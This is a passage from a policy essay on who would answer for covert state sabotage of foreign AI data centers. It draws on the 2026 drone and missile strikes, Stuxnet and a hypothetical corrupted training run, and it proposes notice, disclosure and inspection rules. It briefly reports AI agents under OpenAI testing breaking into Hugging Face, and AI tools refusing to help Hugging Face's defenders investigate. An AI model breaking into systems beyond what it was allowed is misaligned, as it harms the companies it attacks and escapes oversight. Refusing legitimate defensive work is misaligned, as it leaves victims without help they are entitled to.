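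In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider reported survey experiments on the American public that varied how an enemy attacked and how much harm it did. Respondents were less willing to answer a cyberattack with force than a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the harm was comparable. This gives a saboteur some reason to prefer a cyberattack to a missile strike. But the respondents did not have to decide what their country would do, and the attacks they read about did not threaten to leave it permanently behind a rival.

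## Who would answer for a covert attack on a foreign AI data center

The attacks in the war games were invented, but in 2026 states began attacking real data centers. These attacks are good evidence of how vulnerable the sites are and who suffers when they fail. Because the states used drones and missiles and often claimed the attacks openly, we can learn little from them about how a government would handle a secret attack.

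### Open attacks on data centers in 2026

Before sunrise on March 1, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banking, payment and delivery services in the region failed. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site deliberately, to learn how it supported enemy military and intelligence work. American forces used AWS for some of their computing, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that computing, and AWS declined to comment.

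AWS took half a year to establish the full loss. In September it concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had copies elsewhere.

On April 6 an airstrike hit a data center at Sharif University in Tehran that supported Iran's AI platform. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) attributed the strike to Israel and the United States. Hearst, writing for Middle East Eye, reported damage to buildings that housed an AI center but no casualties. A professor called Sharif "a purely academic institution" in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), but Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside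 universities. Of the open attacks, this one most resembles an attack on a rival's AI project, but none of these accounts shows that the attackers chose the building because of its AI work.

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. An attack on a district of Kyiv on September 25 killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). It also damaged the telecom company Datagroup's data center, but Datagroup's services kept running from backup sites. The next day another company, Cosmonova, had to shut down its center, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russia's Defense Ministry justified the strikes by saying the centers processed intelligence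 for Ukraine's forces.

Ukraine responded by attacking three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex announced that two had stopped working and part of the third was disabled, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). Some customers could not access their money, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar had problems. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Repairs would reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

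| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported damage | Who acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Three AWS sites, UAE and Bahrain | Regional outages, some data lost for good | AWS confirmed the damage; Iranian media claimed the Bahrain strike |
| April | Oracle site in Dubai, AWS site in Bahrain | Unverified | Iran's Revolutionary Guards; neither company commented at first |
| April 6 | Sharif University, Tehran | University web services down | Israel gave a general reason for striking universities |
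| July | AWS site in Bahrain | Unverified | Revolutionary Guards; no confirmation from AWS |
| September 25–26 | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | One site damaged, one shut down | Russia's Defense Ministry; Datagroup |
| October 8–11 | Three Yandex sites, Russia | Two halted, one partly disabled | Ukraine and Yandex |
| October 14 | Sberbank site, Balakovo, Russia | Bank reported no disruption | Sberbank; Ukraine said it was answering Russian attacks |
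| October 14 | Ukrsibbank site, Kyiv | Not stated | Russia's Defense Ministry |
| October 19 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Destroyed beyond repair | Datagroup and Russia's Defense Ministry |

The April claims come from bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, and the July claim comes from w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The Russian statements about the later strikes on Kyiv come from Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026) and RIA Novosti's *Российские военные ударили по дата-центру в Киеве* (2026). Datagroup's account of its loss comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

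Several attackers were eager to claim credit. A Ukrainian drone maker, Fire Point, announced on social media that its drones had hit Yandex's largest data center, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site, but Amazon did not confirm it. In October Iran threatened data centers and AI sites in seven Gulf states if the United States and Israel resumed their attacks, according to Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026). Unlike a covert attacker, who has reason to deny everything, a government that wants to frighten an enemy has reason to exaggerate what it has done.

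### No public case of covert state sabotage

As of early December 2026, no credible public report describes a state secretly sabotaging another country's AI project. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such sabotage has never happened, since nobody publicly explained fast16 until 21 years after its makers compiled it.

States spy on AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. Attackers have also stolen data from the AI industry's suppliers and installed backdoors, or hidden ways in, on developers' computers. Google linked one of the largest of these attacks to North Korea, according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. A backdoor could also be used for sabotage, but the newsletter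 describes theft.

One reported attempt to slow American AI relied on persuasion. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that were writing posts against new data centers in the United States, and it believes a Chinese company working for provincial governments ran them. FDD (2026), a Washington research organization, describes the campaign. OpenAI needs data centers, so it has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but its account may still be correct.

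Two other incidents show the risk of blaming a foreign state too quickly. In Beijing, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data, crippling his company's research, because he wanted the server space for himself (OECD, *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, 2026). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Someone who saw only the damage in either case might have suspected a hostile government.

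Someone had to answer for both incidents. A court sent the engineer to prison and ordered him to pay damages. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents in August, and California sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. The investigators knew whom to pursue, and neither the engineer nor OpenAI could classify the evidence, as a government can.

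### Whether the same channels would expose an attack

The public learned about Olympic Games through seven channels. The table measures time from June 2009, when the infection logs begin. The older valve attack existed by November 2007 at the latest, so the whole operation stayed hidden longer than the table shows.

| Channel | What it revealed about Natanz | How long it took | What would differ for a data center |
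|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' counts | Disconnected cascades, but no cause | 8 months | No agency publishes comparable counts |
| Code outside the target | The worm itself | 12 months | The attack might not need code that spreads |
| Private analysts | Sabotage as the purpose, then Natanz as the target | 13 months for the purpose; until 2013 for the best evidence of the target | The developer may treat the evidence as a trade secret |
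| The victim | Damage to some centrifuges | 17 months | Owner, developer and customers may each know only a part |
| Officials and reporters | The presidents' decisions and Israel's role | 3 years | Probably little, but AI may change faster |
| Legislators | A committee chair's complaint that a book had told her more | 3 years | Legislators would have no outside counts to compare with their briefings |
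| Courts | One conviction, for lying about leaks | 7 years | Owners and customers could sue each other |

Stuxnet had to spread because the attackers could not reach Natanz over the internet. Many data centers serve customers online, and an attacker who could reach the target directly would not need a worm that might turn up on a stranger's computer. An attack through a shared software supplier would be riskier for the attacker, because other companies might receive the same code and find it. Outsiders were the first to expose Stuxnet's code, and they might therefore be well placed to expose one data center attack but unable to expose another.

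Even if private analysts suspected sabotage, they would find it harder to investigate than Stuxnet. Any antivirus company could study a copy of Stuxnet, but studying a corrupted training run might require the developer's data, software and saved models, which few companies would give to outsiders. Another difficulty arose after the attack on Hugging Face, when some AI tools refused to help the company investigate because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to the law firm Allens (2026), Hugging Face eventually used its own computers to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

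American AI companies also have close ties to the intelligence services. Constantin notes that a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board and that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. They would know whom to call in Washington after a suspected Chinese attack. Their experience might make a company more willing to keep the matter quiet if the government asked.

The loss of inspectors' counts matters most, because those counts gave the first public sign of trouble at Natanz and later contradicted officials' claims about the damage. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that neither Yandex nor Sberbank said whether the strikes on them had damaged their AI supercomputers. Estimates of how far behind Russian AI was before the strikes also differ. Sberbank estimated up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university quoted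 by the Council on Foreign Relations estimated as much as three to five years. With such an uncertain baseline, nobody could tell whether an attack had set Russia back six months.

Governments can fill this gap with claims that suit them. President Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media after the Yandex strikes because there were fewer Russian bots, but others soon disputed this. A government that carried out covert sabotage could make a similar claim to its legislators, who would have no published record with which to dispute it.

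Officials would probably still talk to reporters, for the same mix of reasons as in 2012. But if a government sabotaged AI projects because it feared losing a race within months, an account published three years later would come too late to change the decision, though it could help people judge it.

### One attack, two versions

Suppose the United States secretly sabotages an AI project that belongs to a company from a rival state. The company trains its model in a rented data center in a third country. A different company owns the building and also serves local banks and hospitals. In one version the attackers corrupt the training run, and in the other they damage the site's power or cooling.

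| Time | Corrupted training run | Damaged power or cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | The president or defense secretary, the attackers and perhaps a few legislators know | The same people know |
| First day | Nobody else notices | The owner and all its customers know that something has failed |
| First months | The developer may see poor results and blame its own work | The host government and insurers look for the cause |
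| After half a year | The developer may have started again or released a faulty model | Customers know what they have lost |
| After several years | Officials may talk to a reporter | Officials may talk, and investigators may have found out how the equipment failed |

If the attack corrupts a training run, only the developer is in a position to detect it, and the developer must first rule out many innocent explanations. Its engineers may have chosen bad data, made a programming error or expected too much of the model. The data center's owner sees computers running normally. The host government has no reason to investigate, because nothing on its territory has visibly broken.

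The loss depends on when the engineers catch the problem and whether they can tell when it began. Say the run takes 100 days, the corruption starts on day 20 and the engineers notice on day 90. If they know when it started, they can go back to a saved copy of the model from day 20 and lose 70 days of work. If they can't date it, they may not trust any saved copy and so have to repeat all 90 days. If they never notice, the developer loses no days but sells a faulty model.

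The developer might keep quiet even after it finds proof, because investors could lose confidence, customers could return the product, and its own government might want to study the attack in secret. Iran waited until late 2010 to admit any damage, and a company has at least as much to lose by admitting it. If the developer stays quiet and no one in Washington talks, the attackers would answer only to the legislators who had received notice.

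Physical damage gives many more people a reason to investigate. Hospitals and banks that use the data center notice within minutes, and the owner has to give them an explanation. The host country's police can treat the failure as a possible crime. If the owner's insurance excludes acts of war, the insurer has a financial reason to show that a state was responsible, while the owner has a reason to argue that it was an accident. The manufacturer of the failed equipment will want to show that its product was not at fault. Together, these parties are better investigators than Natanz had in 2009, and several of them may be willing to go to court.

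Even so, they may establish only how the equipment failed. They would need intelligence or an admission to find out who ordered the attack, and their own government might withhold the intelligence. The attacker could also have made the damage look like wear, as the planners of Olympic Games did.

Physical damage would mostly hurt people who depend on the site that week, including patients who have nothing to do with AI. Corrupting a model would at first hurt only its developer, but it could later hurt anyone who relied on the model, perhaps in countries the attackers never considered. People harmed by a wrong answer would be unlikely to trace it to sabotage years earlier.

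Legislators who had received notice would learn much more from a visible failure, because they could compare the agency's report with the news.

### Private owners and countries in between

The Iranian state was the sole owner of Natanz and could decide for itself whether to protest. If a foreign AI data center were attacked, the AI developer, the building's owner, the owner's other customers and the host country would each have a separate claim.

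The data center's owner may be blamed for a covert attack. After Sberbank reported that the strike on its data center had caused no disruption, a Russian military blogger praised the bank as an example of how businesses can protect their property. According to KSL, President Putin had signed a decree in August that lets the state take over the management of poorly protected facilities. The strike came during an open war, and everyone knew who had sent the drones. If nobody could identify the attacker, customers would have even more reason to accuse the owner of negligence. They could usually sue the owner, but state immunity would make it hard to sue a foreign government.

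The owner might also be a company from the attacker's own country. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all run data centers in the Gulf. If Washington attacked a project in one of them, it would damage an American company's business. Officials could warn the company, but then more people would know about the operation. If they said nothing, the company's engineers might look for the cause in their own work. A company that was warned would also have to decide what to tell its other customers.

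The host country would have a stronger case than Iran had after Stuxnet, since it might have no dispute with the attacker and no secret program to hide. Obama's 2012 directive, since rescinded, would normally have required the host's consent. Asking for it would make the host a participant, but an attack without asking would violate its sovereignty, at least under France's view of international law.

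Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) places some of the responsibility on the United States, arguing that Washington made the data centers targets by treating decisions about where to put them as a test of loyalty and then using the sites for military work. Governments that mix military and civilian computing put civilians in more danger and should tell the host country they are doing it, but this doesn't excuse the attacker. Iran's media claimed to be exposing the Bahrain site's military role, and the public still doesn't know what that role was.

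Host countries also bear lasting costs. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a very large AI site that Iran has threatened, and insuring data centers in the region has become more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After a covert attack, a host country would have no one to seek compensation from.

### Accidents that look like attacks

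Data centers also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government that fears sabotage has to decide which failures to investigate. Its suspicions can strongly affect that decision.

Suppose 50 large data centers in a country have serious power or cooling failures in a year and one of the failures is sabotage. Investigators know of a clue that appears in 90 percent of sabotage cases and 5 percent of accidents. They would expect to find it in 0.9 sabotage cases and in 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 accidents. The chance that a failure with this clue was sabotage is therefore

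0.9 / (0.9 + 2.45) = 27 percent

Now suppose that officials in a crisis assume from the start that half of the failures are attacks. The same clue then gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95 percent

These numbers are invented, but two governments really could examine the same broken pump and reach opposite conclusions, each reasoning soundly from its own assumptions. An accident during a dispute over AI could then lead to retaliation against a country that had done nothing. Accountability would fail because the accused government could not prove that it had not carried out a secret operation.

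Analysts already read hostile intent into ambiguous evidence. TIME's *Exclusive: Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a report predicting that deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers will slow "mysteriously" and that this will be a sign that China is diverting them to its own sites. China could do that, but a worldwide building boom would also lengthen waiting times, so the delays alone would not be evidence of a Chinese decision. A better test would be whether deliveries slowed more for American AI companies than for other foreign buyers of the same equipment.

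### Earlier notice to legislators

Congress could require notice before any secret attack that is likely to affect civilians or a third country, even when the armed forces carry it out. Congress may now learn of a sensitive military cyber operation only afterwards. The notice could state who depends on the site, how the attackers would stop the operation, and what evidence suggests that the target is dangerous enough to justify the attack. Legislators would also need a few technical specialists of their own.

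The law already expects notice before most covert actions, and officials can limit the most sensitive notices to eight people. The usual objections to giving notice first are that every extra person might leak and that a chance to attack may last only hours. Leaks are a real danger, since one could expose an agent inside the target, but the eight-person limit reduces the risk. An attack on an AI project would also need long preparation, so officials would have time to brief legislators before anyone has to decide.

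Congress could go further and require a majority of the eight to approve an attack. Besides causing delay, this might make legislators who had voted for an attack less willing to investigate it if it went wrong, because they would share the blame.

### Later disclosure

A law could require the government to publish a few basic facts about each operation, say five years after it ends, or sooner if the victim publicly exposes it. The government would have to name the official who approved the operation, say when legislators learned of it, and report any known harm to bystanders. It could still keep its methods, agents and partners secret.

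The best argument for secrecy is that it can prevent a war. An American confession to Stuxnet might have forced Iran's leaders to retaliate. This is a good reason for silence during a crisis, but a weaker one years later. The rule could still lose the United States some cooperation, because an ally might refuse to join an operation that its partner would someday acknowledge. Dutch voters would probably think the rule worth that loss, since their ministers still refuse to say who decided what.

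Disclosure after five years would not help a bank or hospital that had lost its data center. The government could quietly pay compensation without accepting legal liability, but the payment would suggest who was responsible.

### Independent review

An independent body with access to the secret evidence could have checked the 2010 briefing to Obama against the inspectors' counts. After an attack on an AI data center, such a body would need specialists to judge whether a training run had failed and whether the target had been as close to a breakthrough as the agency claimed.

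Intelligence agencies can reasonably object that a reviewer might not understand the operation or might slow it down. Starting the review after the attack avoids the delay, and the risk of misunderstanding is a reason to choose reviewers carefully. Finding independent reviewers would be harder, because the few people who know enough about both AI and secret operations tend to have worked for the agencies or companies involved.

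A domestic body would still answer to the attacker's government and not to the victims. An international commission can hear both sides, as the American-German commission on the Black Tom explosion did, but that commission's ruling came 23 years after the explosion.

### Agreed inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections mainly so that states can see how far rivals have advanced. Inspectors could also help establish what happened after a failure. They could record how many AI chips a site normally runs and how much power it uses, then measure both again after an incident to assess the physical damage. Detecting a corrupted model would require access to the training records, which companies would resist much more strongly.

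Inspection reports can help attackers as well as inform the public. The IAEA's reports on Natanz showed both groups how many cascades were out of service. A saboteur could use published figures on data centers to choose a target and then check whether the attack had worked. Inspectors could reduce this danger by publishing national totals some months late and keeping the details of each site confidential, but the public would then learn less than it did about Natanz, and learn it later.

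The United States and China may not agree to any of this soon, but host countries don't have to wait for them. A government that allows foreign companies to build large data centers could require them to report serious failures promptly as a condition of the permit, and have its own investigators examine the equipment. It would then have evidence that neither the owner nor the attacker controlled. It might still not publish that evidence, especially if it depended on the suspected attacker for chips or protection.
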